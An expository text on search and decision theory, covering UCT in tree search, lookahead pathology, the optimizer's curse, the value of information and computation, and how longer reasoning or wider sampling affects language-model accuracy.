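The most common way to select moves is UCT, which stands for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". At each position *s*, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(*a*) + *c* × √(ln *n*(*s*) / *n*(*a*)).

Here Q(*a*) is the average result after move *a*, *n*(*s*) is the number of visits to position *s*, and *n*(*a*) is the number of times the program has tried the move. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves the program has rarely tried. The designer sets the balance between them with the constant *c*. On the opponent's turns, the program reverses the values, so it follows moves that are good for the opponent.

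Suppose a program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried move A 80 times with an average of 0.60 and move B 20 times with an average of 0.50. If *c* is 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and B scores 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98, so the program tries B next. If that leads to a win, worth 1, B's average rises to (20 × 0.50 + 1) / 21 = 0.52. If *c* were 0.2, A would have scored 0.65 and B 0.60, and the program would have chosen A.

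Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced UCT in 2006 and proved that it finds the best move if it runs for long enough. In 2007, Pierre-Arnaud Coquelin and Rémi Munos showed that in the worst case the time required grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree. Neither result guarantees that a longer run gives a better move than a shorter one.

### When looking further makes decisions worse

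In the early 1980s, Donald Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl each found that deeper minimax searches can lead to worse decisions, an effect called lookahead pathology. A program with this problem would have played better if it had stopped searching earlier, whereas in an ordinary search failure the program plays badly however long it runs.

Beal analysed a simple model and found that values carried up the tree by minimax were less reliable than evaluating the position directly, because a mistake about one leaf can reverse the verdict on the position above it. Suppose that every position has two moves and the same probability of being a win, independently of its neighbours. (This requires 61.8 per cent of positions to be wins for the player about to move.) Suppose also that the evaluation function misjudges 10 per cent of positions at every depth. To recognise a lost position by looking one step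 ahead, the program has to judge both resulting positions correctly, and it fails 19 per cent of the time. For winning positions, it fails about 7 per cent of the time. The overall error rate rises from 10 per cent with no lookahead to 11.7 per cent after one step, 14.1 per cent after two and 19.3 per cent after four.

Nau found that in a large class of game trees, deeper searches made decisions increasingly random unless they reached the end of the game. Pearl calculated that minimax can avoid this only if the evaluation function becomes over 50 per cent more accurate with each step down the tree. Few evaluation functions improve that quickly, yet chess programs clearly gain from searching deeper. Nau attributed this to neighbouring positions having similar values in chess but independent values in the pathological games. Pearl argued that real games have "traps", early endings whose value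 is certain, and that a deeper search finds more of them.

*A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013; first presented in 1985) tested Pearl's idea with a board-splitting game. Two players start with a square board covered at random with ones and zeros. The first player divides the board vertically into equal parts and keeps one part, which the second player then divides horizontally in the same way. They continue until one square is left, and the second player wins if it contains a one.

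The usual evaluation function for this game counts the ones on the board. It judges single boards fairly well, but minimax searches that use it become pathological when the game is large enough. Abramson's alternative also counts the ones, but recognises some boards as certain wins. For example, if a board has a complete row of ones, the second player can win by always keeping the part that contains the row.

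Abramson generated 100 random games for each size of board. One player looked only at the next move, while the other looked further ahead by varying amounts, and both used the same evaluation function. The function that recognised certain wins avoided pathology wherever counting alone led to it. It also helped in smaller games. In one with 12 levels, a player who could look ahead to the tenth level won 66 games out of 100 by counting alone and 90 by also recognising wins. Every line of play in this game tree ends at the same depth, so the pathology was cured by knowing the exact value of some positions, even though the game was not about to end there.

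The role of early endings is less clear in other games. *Predicting the Performance of Minimax and Product in Game-Tree Searching* (Chi and Nau, 2013) compares minimax with the product rule in kalah, a game in which players capture stones. The product rule treats evaluations as independent probabilities of winning. If two moves have winning chances of 0.6 and 0.5, minimax values the position at 0.6, while the product rule gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8, the chance that at least one move wins.

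At a search depth of seven, minimax did better in only 42 per cent of the pairs of games in which one method outperformed the other. When Chi and Nau changed the rules so that the game no longer ended early, minimax did better in 70 per cent. Early endings made minimax do worse, the opposite of what Pearl's and Abramson's work suggests. Chi and Nau found that a better predictor was how often the evaluation function ranked a losing position at least as high as a winning one. But their experiment compared two methods at the same depth, so it does not directly test whether early endings prevent pathology.

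Another possible remedy is to change how a program combines its evaluations. Nau, Purdom and Tzeng (2013) tested a rule halfway between minimax and the product rule in *An Evaluation of Two Alternatives to Minimax*, which also dates from 1985. At a depth of eight in one board-splitting game, the rule won 77 per cent of the decisive pairs against minimax. But in Othello, which people actually play, minimax did markedly better than either this rule or the product rule. Both alternatives also rule out alpha-beta pruning, because every leaf affects the final value, so on the same computer they would have to beat a much deeper minimax search.

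Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, brought these explanations together. Their simulations pointed to three factors that make pathology worse:

- **A high branching factor.** The program has more positions to misjudge at each step.
- **Low local similarity.** The values of nearby positions have little to do with each other. In chess, by contrast, a player who is a queen ahead usually stays ahead for the next few moves.
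- **Low granularity.** The evaluation function has few distinct values, so it often scores good and bad moves the same.

They also found pathological situations in two chess endgames, a modified version of kalah and the 8-puzzle, in which one player slides numbered tiles into order. They concluded that pathology was more common than people had thought. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006), it is also a practical problem for route-finding programs.

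Hidden information and chance can make deep searches unreliable too. *Teamwork Under Extreme Uncertainty* (Sarantinos, 2022) describes a program for Pokémon battles, in which both players move at once and neither knows everything about the other's team. Each extra turn of search requires more guesses about the opponent's move, the hidden information and random events. Sarantinos concluded from analysing the game that its trees were pathological, meaning that searching deeper can lead to worse decisions, and limited the main search to two turns. The program peaked at 33rd in the world in one popular format.

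### Critical moves and the loss of the signal

Before Nguyen and Ramanujan's work, researchers did not know whether UCT could be pathological in two-player games. They invented a family of "critical win-loss games", in which every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move loses. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with a probability called the critical rate. Every move by a winning player is therefore safe at a critical rate of 0, and only one is safe at a rate of 1.

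Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT for between 10 and 100,000 iterations. They measured accuracy by how often UCT chose a winning first move, and divided its accuracy at each budget by its accuracy after 10 iterations. A ratio below 1 indicates pathology. For example, if accuracy fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the ratio would be 0.75.

At a critical rate of 1, they found pathology regardless of the branching factor, evaluation function or value of *c*. At 0.9, it was clearest when there were many possible moves and UCT spread its search widely. At 0.5, it was almost absent. Alpha-beta search was also pathological, particularly at rates of 0.7 or more.

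UCT can fail in this way even when every evaluation is correct, because it averages the values. In one example, a game has two moves at each turn and a critical rate of 1, and one first move wins while the other loses. The table shows the percentage of positions that are wins for the first player at each level below the two first moves.

| Steps below the first move | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference |
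|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 37.5 | 31.3 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 34.4 | 32.8 | 1.6 |

The difference halves with every step because the positions after a winning move include many in which the first player has since blundered, and the positions after a losing move include many in which the opponent has blundered. Most positions in a large tree are near the bottom, so the averages for the two moves become almost equal as the search grows. The choice can then depend on which positions the program happened to visit. Minimax with perfect evaluations would avoid this problem, because it ignores the blunders and carries the correct result up from any depth.

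In general, each step multiplies the difference by 1 − γ(1 − 1/*b*), where γ is the critical rate. With two moves and a critical rate of 0.5, the factor is 0.75, and the difference after six steps is still 18 percentage points. With ten moves and a critical rate of 1, the factor is 0.1.

UCT normally searches mostly promising moves, which slows the loss. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT is pathological at a critical rate of 1, even with perfect evaluations, if *c* is at least √(*N*³ / (2 ln *N*)) for a search of *N* positions. Such a large *c* forces UCT to explore the tree evenly, level by level. For 100 positions, this minimum is about 330, which is huge when results range from 0 to 1, but in their experiments pathology often appeared at far lower values.

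Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches to judge which moves were winning, and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of sampled chess positions had a critical rate above 0.9. Stockfish still gains from longer searches, so critical moves alone do not make a whole game pathological. One difference between chess and their model is that the model draws each position's evaluation at random, independently of its neighbours, while chess evaluations usually change gradually. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether UCT behaves pathologically in real applications.

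### The optimizer's curse

A larger search also affects the program's estimate of how good its chosen action is. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average, because the top option is often one whose estimate was too high. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the example of supermarket queues, where the queue a shopper picks tends to be slower than expected.

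Suppose all the options are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives 1.54 for ten options, and its formula gives about 2.5 for 100. An engineer who tries 100 useless changes to a program should therefore expect the one with the highest estimate to look about 2.5 standard deviations better than it is.

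This bias never makes the chosen option look worse than it is on average. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best option's error averages zero, so the chosen option's error must average zero or more.

The bias is smaller when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, recalculated it for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. When Δ is 1, the chosen option is overestimated by 0.54 on average (the original paper gave 0.22) and is the best one 73 per cent of the time. When Δ is 3, the overestimate is 0.07 and the chosen option is the best one 98 per cent of the time. The bias is also smaller when the options share errors. If a program overvalues knights by the same amount in every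 position it compares, the ranking does not change.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what was known beforehand. If the true values are normally distributed with mean *m* and variance τ², and the error in an estimate *v* has variance σ², the expected true value is

*m* + (τ² / (τ² + σ²)) × (*v* − *m*).

When the two variances are equal, this correction halves the distance between the estimate and the mean. If the average option is worth 0, an option estimated at 2.5 then has an expected value of 1.25. Choosing the option with the highest corrected value removes the expected disappointment if the assumed distributions are right.

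If all the estimates are equally noisy and the options have the same prior mean, the correction doesn't change the ranking. Otherwise it can change the choice. Suppose the true values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. One option has an estimate of 3 with an error variance of 4, and another has an estimate of 1.5 with an error variance of 1. The corrected values are 0.6 and 0.75, so the second option is better. A search program faces this problem when it compares a move it has examined thoroughly with one it has barely looked at.

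Ben-Haim objects that people often don't know the distributions, and describes one alternative, which is to set a minimum acceptable value and choose the option that can tolerate the largest errors and still meet it. In the example, this favours the second option if the minimum is below 0 and the first if it is above 0, so the difficult part becomes choosing the minimum.

The estimates themselves can supply part of the missing information. If the noise has a variance of 1 and the estimates for many options also have a variance of about 1, the options probably differ very little, and the correction should be almost total. A hierarchical analysis estimates the spread of the true values in this way. Smith and Winkler used one, and *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, describes a paper that took the same approach a year later.

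### Longer reasoning and wider sampling in language models

A language model can use more computation on a question by reasoning longer before it answers, or by producing several answers and choosing among them. Longer reasoning usually helps with hard problems, as it did on Realtime-Bench when the clock was paused, but researchers have found tasks where it makes answers worse.

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for such tasks. In one, the question begins with a statement such as "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits there are. Up to five irrelevant mathematical statements or pieces of code come in between. The answer is always two.

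When the distractions were mathematical, Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent as it reasoned for longer. When the distractions were pieces of code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent, while OpenAI's o3 improved when asked to reason for longer. The models' written reasoning sometimes included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant details.

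DeepSeek R1's accuracy dropped the most, from 70 to 30 per cent with five mathematical distractions. Gema and colleagues measured this drop by collecting five answers to each question and ranking them by length. The model may have given longer answers because it was already confused, so this comparison does not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors. When they instead varied the amount of reasoning they requested, R1's drop disappeared but Opus 4's remained.

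Their other tasks suggest what goes wrong. When models had to predict grades from several pieces of information, longer reasoning led them from sensible assumptions to plausible but irrelevant factors. A few worked examples largely fixed this. On logic puzzles with many linked clues, all the models got worse with longer reasoning in at least some conditions, but accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic tests. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose failures in models from 2025, so the results show that these failures exist but not that they are common.

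Training can change how a model responds to a larger budget. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes models that answer questions about sound. An untrained model's accuracy fell sharply as its reasoning got longer, and standard training produced erratic results. When training rewarded the quality of the reasoning as well as the answer, accuracy rose with length to 76.5 per cent. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised the peak to 77.1 per cent, at only 35 to 40 tokens.

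Wider sampling raises the chance that at least one answer is right. If a model is right 20 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, ten attempts have an 89 per cent chance of including a right answer. The user still has to pick it out. More attempts can only help if a computer can check the answers exactly, as with a formal proof, but the optimizer's curse applies if the user relies on a fallible score.

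How much this matters depends on the kind of errors. Suppose that the quality of the answers and the errors in their scores are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 answers has an expected quality of 1.1, and the highest-scoring of 100 has an expected quality of 1.8. Sampling more answers still helps in this case, although the highest score is on average twice the quality of the answer that received it.

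Rare but serious scoring errors are more harmful. Suppose that 20 per cent of answers are right, 79 per cent are wrong and get low scores, and 1 per cent are wrong but score higher than any right answer. With one sample, the user gets a right answer 20 per cent of the time. This figure peaks at 83 per cent with 14 samples, then falls to 37 per cent with 100, because more samples are more likely to include one of the high-scoring wrong answers.

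### Plotting decision quality against search effort

Theory only roughly predicts which of these patterns a procedure will follow. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend that users of tree search plot its performance at different computation budgets before relying on it. The same check works for language models.

The budgets should increase by a constant factor, such as two or ten, because each equal increase in depth multiplies the work by the same amount. The test situations should resemble the ones that the procedure will meet. Results for sharp and quiet positions should be plotted separately so that gains in one group do not hide losses in the other. Where the true answer is unknown, the tester can judge decisions against a much deeper search, as Nguyen and Ramanujan did for chess with 20-ply Stockfish searches, though the deeper search may share the errors of the procedure under test.

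If the curve is still rising, a larger search is worthwhile as long as the gain justifies the extra computation. If it is flat, effort is better directed elsewhere. If it falls, the designer can limit the search to the budget at the peak while looking for the cause. The cause may be an evaluation function that misses certain wins, too much exploration, or a scoring method that favors wrong answers. A fixed limit is crude because some decisions need more search than others, but stopping rules can adjust the budget to each case.

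Small differences between budgets may be due to chance. When a procedure is right about 80 per cent of the time, a test of 500 decisions has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. The peak of the curve also tends to overstate accuracy, because it is the highest of several noisy estimates. If five budgets were equally good and the tester used separate decisions for each, the best would look about 2 points better than it was. Testing the chosen budget again on new decisions gives an estimate without this bias.

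## Deciding when to stop computing and what to compute next

A chess program with a fixed search budget for each move spends as much time on an obvious recapture as on a difficult sacrifice. It can use its time better if it decides after each computation whether to run another and which one. To do this, it has to estimate the value of the next computation. Decision theorists first worked out the value of information from outside, such as a weather forecast, and much of their reasoning also applies to the results of computations.

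### Free information

In 1967, I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof. Suppose that someone can either choose an act now or first see the result of a free experiment. Let g(*j*, *k*) be the probability of result *k* multiplied by the expected utility of act *j* given that result. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all the results, so the decision is worth

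max over *j* of Σ g(*j*, *k*), with the sum over *k*.

Someone who waits can pick a different act for each result, so the decision is worth

Σ (max over *j* of g(*j*, *k*)), again with the sum over *k*.

The act that is best without the experiment is still available after every result, so the best act for each result contributes at least as much as that act would. The second sum is therefore at least as large as the first, and it is strictly larger if some possible result would make a different act better.

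In the example of the walker with the umbrella, the chance of rain is 0.6, and a free forecast is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it rains. The table gives g for each act and forecast.

| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2.8 | 2.2 | 5 |
| Leave it | 0.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Better act for each forecast | 2.8 | 3.2 | 6 |

The forecast raises the expected utility from 5 to 6. A forecast that was right only 55 per cent of the time would be worth nothing, because the walker would take the umbrella whatever it predicted.

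The proof assumes that getting the information changes nothing else. Skyrms's counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check, which uses it up. The proof also assumes that the decision-maker is certain they will update their probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Someone who expected to misread the result could have a good reason not to look.

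The theorem also fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for as well as by what it causes. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A fairly reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box only if the predictor expected the person to take that box alone. If the person can look inside the opaque box first, they will want both boxes whatever they see, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. Skyrms concludes that an evidential decision theorist would presumably refuse to look.

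Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* discusses exceptions from game theory and imprecise probabilities. In a game devised by Martin Osborne, two players don't know which of two equally likely states they are in. Player 2 has a safe move that is best on average, and Player 1's best reply to it gives each player a payoff of 2. If Player 2 learns the state, a different move becomes better than the safe one. Player 1 knows this and switches to a defensive move, which leaves Player 2 with at most 1.5. Player 2 can't avoid this loss by ignoring the information, because Player 1 still expects them to use it. Player 2 therefore does better to refuse the information.

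Wheeler's other exception involves only one person. Suppose someone can say only that Germany's chance of winning the next World Cup is between 0.1 and 0.9. They can either pay 50 cents or accept a bet that also involves a fair coin. They win €1 if Germany wins and the coin lands heads, or if Germany doesn't win and the coin lands tails. Otherwise they lose €1. Before they see the coin, their chance of winning the bet is 0.5 whatever Germany's chance is, so its expected value is 0 and they accept it. After they see the coin, their chance of winning could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, so the bet's expected value could be as low as −80 cents. If they choose by the worst case, they then pay the 50 cents however the coin landed, so they would rather not see it.

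This exception depends on both the cautious decision rule and the range of probabilities. It disappears if the person settles on a single probability for Germany or can commit to the bet before the toss.

### When the information is one's own calculation

The result of a calculation already follows from what a person knows, as in Savage's bet on a digit of π. A perfectly coherent person would already be certain of the result and could learn nothing by calculating.

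Skyrms shows that Good's theorem can cover someone who is "just going to think". The main condition is that their current probabilities equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have afterwards. This condition fails if they expect the thinking to push their beliefs in a particular direction.

Calculating usually costs something, though, and Schwarz, in *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, sets out an argument that any cost at all makes it a mistake. Take the earlier example of an agent at a fork, who can turn either way at once or calculate first. If *p* is the probability that the calculation favours left and *c* is its cost, then

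EU(calculate) = *p* × EU(left) + (1 − *p*) × EU(right) − *c*.

An average of two numbers is never greater than the larger one, so calculating is always worse than choosing the better option immediately. The argument assumes that the calculation's result is independent of the state of the world, which seems reasonable because the calculation uses only the agent's own probabilities and utilities.

But the formula treats calculating like tossing a coin, because it uses the same expected utilities whichever way the calculation comes out. A walker who doesn't know the answer should expect more from the umbrella if the calculation favours it than if it doesn't. If the walker thinks the calculation is equally likely to favour either act, the formula values the calculation at 4.5 − *c*, but it is really worth 5 − *c*.

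One of two replies Schwarz considers is that going left on instinct is also a way of deciding, so the fair comparison is between calculating and following instinct. Schwarz doubts this, because a person at a fork can just go left. If they first had to choose a way of deciding, they would also need a way of making that choice, and so on without end.

The other reply is that a coherent agent who knows their own probabilities and utilities also knows the result of the calculation, so they don't need to do it. An agent who doesn't know the result is not coherent, and it is unclear whether maximising expected utility is still the right standard for them. Schwarz concludes that answering the question requires a good model of agents with bounded rationality.

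Researchers on metareasoning, which is reasoning about what to compute, treat the unknown results of calculations like unknown facts. Sezener and Dayan (2020), in *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS*, point out that a planning program can know exactly how its environment works and still be uncertain about the value of an action, because it has not done the necessary computations. The designer can assign probabilities to the results of those computations, then weigh the expected benefit of each one against the time and other resources it uses. The designer can use this method even though it doesn't settle how a coherent agent could be uncertain about logic.

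### The value of computation

J. E. Matheson proposed in 1968 that a decision-maker could choose computations by how much they should improve the decision. In the same year, Good independently suggested using this idea to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald later turned it into a general theory of metareasoning and tested it in Othello, with encouraging results. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write the value of a computation *c* as

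VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max over *a* of EU(*a* | *b*′)] − max over *a* of EU(*a* | *b*) − cost(*c*).

Here *b* is what the agent believes now, *b*′ is what it will believe after the computation, and *a* ranges over the possible actions. The agent should run the computation with the highest value, and act when no computation has a positive value.

*Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies the idea to a medical emergency. A 75-year-old patient in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. She needs a mechanical ventilator at once if her lungs are failing, but if they are not, the ventilator could mean a long stay in hospital and a high risk of pneumonia. Doctors should use it if the probability of respiratory failure is above some threshold. A computer can calculate that probability from her symptoms, but her condition may get worse during the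 calculation.

The program narrows the upper and lower limits on the probability in steps. In a typical case, the gap between them halved every 36 seconds on the computer that Horvitz and colleagues used. If the threshold for treatment is 0.4 and the limits after 72 seconds are 0.5 and 0.75, the doctors should act, because more computing can't change the decision even though the exact probability is still unknown. One way of dividing up the full calculation had 144 parts, which would have taken almost half an hour at about 12 seconds each.

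Horvitz and colleagues' rule is to stop when, for every possible length of further computing, the expected benefit is less than the loss from computing for that long. Checking only the next step is simpler but can make a program stop too early.

### Hay and colleagues' metalevel problem

*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) treats the choice of computations as a decision problem of its own. A program has several options with unknown utilities, and can run computations that give it information about those utilities. After every result, the program either runs another computation or stops and takes the option with the highest expected utility. It aims to maximise the expected utility of the option it takes, minus a fixed penalty *c* for each computation it runs.

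In the simplest case there are two options. One is known to be worth 0.5. The other either succeeds (worth 1) or fails (worth 0), and its success rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The program can simulate this second option. After *s* successes and *f* failures, its expected value is

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

Before any simulation, both options have an expected value of 0.5. The first simulation has an even chance of success. A success raises the second option's expected value to 2/3, so the program would choose it. A failure lowers it to 1/3, so the program would choose the known option. With one simulation, the choice is therefore worth

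0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.583.

The gain is 0.083, so the simulation pays if it costs less than that.

Later simulations move the estimate less. Hay and colleagues prove that after *n* simulations, the next one can add at most λ(1 − λ)/(*n* + 3) to the value of the choice, where λ is the value of the known option. If λ is 0.5 and *c*, the amount deducted for each simulation, is 0.01, this maximum falls to *c* when *n* is 22. It keeps falling as *n* grows, so no later simulation can add more than *c*, and the optimal policy runs at most 22 simulations.

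Working backwards from the 22nd simulation shows that the exact policy is to stop as soon as successes and failures differ by two, or after five simulations if they never do. This policy uses 2.8 simulations on average, and its expected utility is 0.577 after subtracting the utility lost to simulating.

### Stopping too early

A myopic policy decides whether to compute further as if at most one more computation were allowed. Hay and colleagues prove that whenever this policy continues, the optimal policy would too, so the myopic policy never computes for too long. But it often stops too early, because changing a decision can take more than one computation.

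In the same example, the second option has an expected value of 2/3 after one success. Another success would raise this to 3/4, and a failure would lower it to 1/2, equal to the value of the known option. Neither result would give the program a reason to switch, so the myopic value of a second simulation is zero, even before subtracting anything for the computation it uses. The myopic policy therefore stops after one simulation, however little computation the next one would take.

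When each simulation reduces utility by 0.01, stopping after one does little harm, since the myopic policy's net expected utility is 0.573 compared with the optimal 0.577. When each simulation reduces utility by only 0.001, the policy still stops after one and gets 0.582, while a program that always ran nine would get 0.605. The myopic policy is therefore least reliable when each simulation reduces utility very little.

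Hay and colleagues propose a "blinkered" policy as a compromise. It allows for any number of further computations, but only about one option at a time, which breaks a large problem into small ones that a computer can solve exactly. In simulations with 25 options, it significantly outperformed all the other policies they tested, including the myopic one.

### Deliberation with no upper limit

The optimal policy's average number of computations is finite. It can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per computation, because otherwise the program would do better to stop at once. In the example, knowing the success rate exactly would raise the value of the choice from 0.5 to 0.625. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.01, the optimal policy averages at most 12.5 simulations.

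A limit on the average number of simulations does not limit the number in every run. Suppose the unknown success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3, with equal probability, and the other option is still worth 0.5. Only the difference between the numbers of successes and failures now matters. If 100 simulations produce 50 of each, the two rates are again equally likely, as they were at the start, so if the first simulation was worth running, the next one is too. In the earlier example, an equal split after many simulations would have shown that the success rate was close to 0.5 and that the choice hardly mattered.

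At a cost of 0.005 per simulation, for instance, the optimal policy stops when the difference reaches two. From a tie, the chance of another tie two simulations later is 4/9, though Hay and colleagues give 1/3. Very long runs are therefore rare but always possible. Even under the optimal policy, about 0.15 per cent of runs last 18 simulations or more and so cost at least 0.09, which is more than the 0.083 that perfect information is worth here.

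How long a program has been computing can still matter. If its designer is unsure of the probabilities, an unusually long tie may be evidence that the options are nearly equal and that the model is wrong.

### Choosing the next computation

A convenient rule would score each option using only what the program knows about that option, then always simulate the one with the highest score. John Gittins proved that a rule of this kind is optimal for bandit problems under certain conditions. In these problems, a player repeatedly chooses between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and keeps whatever each one pays.

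Hay and colleagues show with a small example that no such score works in general for computations. Option 1 is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option 2 is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. A third option has a known value. The program can compute the exact value of option 1 or option 2, and each computation reduces its utility by 0.2. The table gives the net expected utility of each first step if the program continues optimally.

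| Value of the third option | Examine option 1 first | Examine option 2 first | Choose at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.00 |

Changing the value of the third option reverses the order of the other two, although nothing about them has changed. If option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25, the program can switch immediately to the third option when that option is worth 1, but when it is worth 0, the program would have to spend more computation examining option 1.

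Monte Carlo tree search usually chooses its simulations with UCT, which applies a bandit rule at every position. Hay and colleagues argue that this is a mistake at the root, where the program chooses its real move. A gambler has good reason to avoid a slot machine that pays badly because each pull costs money, but a simulated loss does the program no more harm than a simulated win.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) explains the difference between bandit problems and planning in terms of regret, which is how much worse an action is than the best one. A bandit rule is designed to keep the total regret of all its trials low, but a planning program needs low regret only for the action it finally takes. UCT uses a bandit rule, so it avoids simulating moves that look poor, even when simulating them would help the program choose.

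In the example with two options, simulating the known option can't reveal anything. A bandit rule would still simulate it in most trials if the other option seemed worse. Bandit rules also don't specify when to stop, because their designers assumed the trials would continue forever.

### The Go experiment

Hay and colleagues tested an alternative in Go, where UCT had been particularly successful. Without reliable prior probabilities for the moves, they calculated an upper limit on the value of another simulation. If the leading move has an average result of *x* and another move has an average of *y* after *n* simulations, one more simulation of the second move is worth at most

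(2(1 − *x*) / *n*) × e^(−1.37*n*(*x* − *y*)²).

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.5, this limit is about 0.002 after 100 simulations and less than one billionth after 1,000. A similar formula applies to the leading move, which is worth simulating only if its average might fall below that of its closest rival.

They modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to use these limits when choosing which of its candidate moves to simulate. Deeper in the tree it still used UCT, because simulations there have a different purpose, estimating the value of a position. The program stopped simulating when no simulation could be worth more than a threshold, and saved its unused simulations for later moves.

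It played 1,000 games per setting against the original UCT version on a 9 × 9 board. With a threshold of one millionth, it won 64 per cent of games at 10,000 simulations per move, a lead of about 100 Elo points. The advantage was smaller with fewer simulations, because stopping early led to poor moves, and with many more, because the saved simulations added little.

The 64 per cent is the best of several results, so it is probably a little too high. But the standard error for 1,000 games is only about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain most of the lead. It is harder to say how much of the lead came from choosing better simulations and how much from saving simulations for later moves. Hay and colleagues used one of Pachi's simpler engines to keep other features from obscuring the comparison.

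Sezener and Dayan extended the method beyond the first move. In their example, one room has two boxes of money and another has five. A person chooses a room and may then keep one box. If they can't look inside the boxes before choosing one, the rooms are equally good. If they can, the room with five boxes is better. For amounts spread evenly between £0 and £100, the best of two boxes averages £67 and the best of five averages £83. Similarly, a program that will have time to compute again after its first move should give more value to moves that leave it more uncertain options.

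Sezener and Dayan calculated the value of a move in two ways, assuming either no further computation after the move or unlimited computation. In a small version of peg solitaire, the method that assumed no further computation did best with small budgets, while the one that assumed unlimited computation tied for best with large budgets. Both calculations can take a lot of computation, so they may be worthwhile only when the simulations themselves are slow.

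### Learning which computations to run

Calculating the exact value of every possible computation is usually impractical, so *Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) has a program learn an approximation. Before costs are subtracted, the true value of a computation lies between its myopic value, which ignores all later computations, and the value of perfect information, which assumes the program will learn everything. The method takes a weighted average of such measures, subtracts an estimated cost, and adjusts the weights by trial and error.

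In the earlier example, after one successful simulation, the myopic value of another is 0 and the value of perfect information is 0.042. Putting a third of the weight on the latter gives an estimate of 0.014. If each simulation reduces utility by 0.01, the program would continue, as the optimal policy does.

Callaway and colleagues tested the method on a version of Hay and colleagues' problem with two to five uncertain options and at most 24 simulations. The learned policy had an average net utility of 0.654, or 99.1 per cent of the optimal 0.660. The myopic policy got 0.60, and a policy that always ran as many simulations as possible got 0.20. The blinkered policy did about as well as the learned one, but it does not apply directly to planning several steps ahead. On planning problems small enough to solve exactly, the learned policy reached 98.4 per cent of the optimum.

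They also imagined an emergency manager with 24 hours to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit, so the manager should evacuate a city if its risk of being badly hit is above 5 per cent. The learned policy chose which city to simulate next, and led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities. Each choice took a few milliseconds and each simulation took at least 15 minutes, so the time spent choosing was negligible. It would not be negligible if the simulations were as quick as the choices.

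### Controlling the length of a language model's reasoning

The same problem arises at every token when a language model reasons before it answers. Asking the model for a certain length of reasoning can be an unreliable way to control when it stops. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gave two Qwen3 models school mathematics problems and a target number of reasoning tokens. The smaller model used 433 tokens when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. The length depended mainly on the problem, and accuracy was about the same for every target.

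Developers therefore usually train models to control their own length. De Sabbata and colleagues made an early attempt to base this training on the value of computation. Their score for a chain of reasoning *z* is

log P(right answer | question, *z*) − log P(right answer | question) − γ × (length of *z*),

where P is the model's own probability of giving the right answer, and γ sets the price of a token. Reasoning that raises this probability from 0.2 to 0.8 earns log 4, or about 1.4, before the charge for length. Reasoning on a question that the model could already answer earns almost nothing, so any length counts against it.

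De Sabbata and colleagues had the model write four chains of reasoning for each question, then trained it on those that scored above the average for that question. After five rounds, a model with 8 billion parameters averaged 63.5 per cent accuracy and used 146 tokens. An established training method that rewarded only correct answers reached 61.9 per cent with 215 tokens. The new method also shortened the reasoning more on easy questions than on hard ones, so the models had learned to adjust its length to the difficulty of the question as well as to write less.

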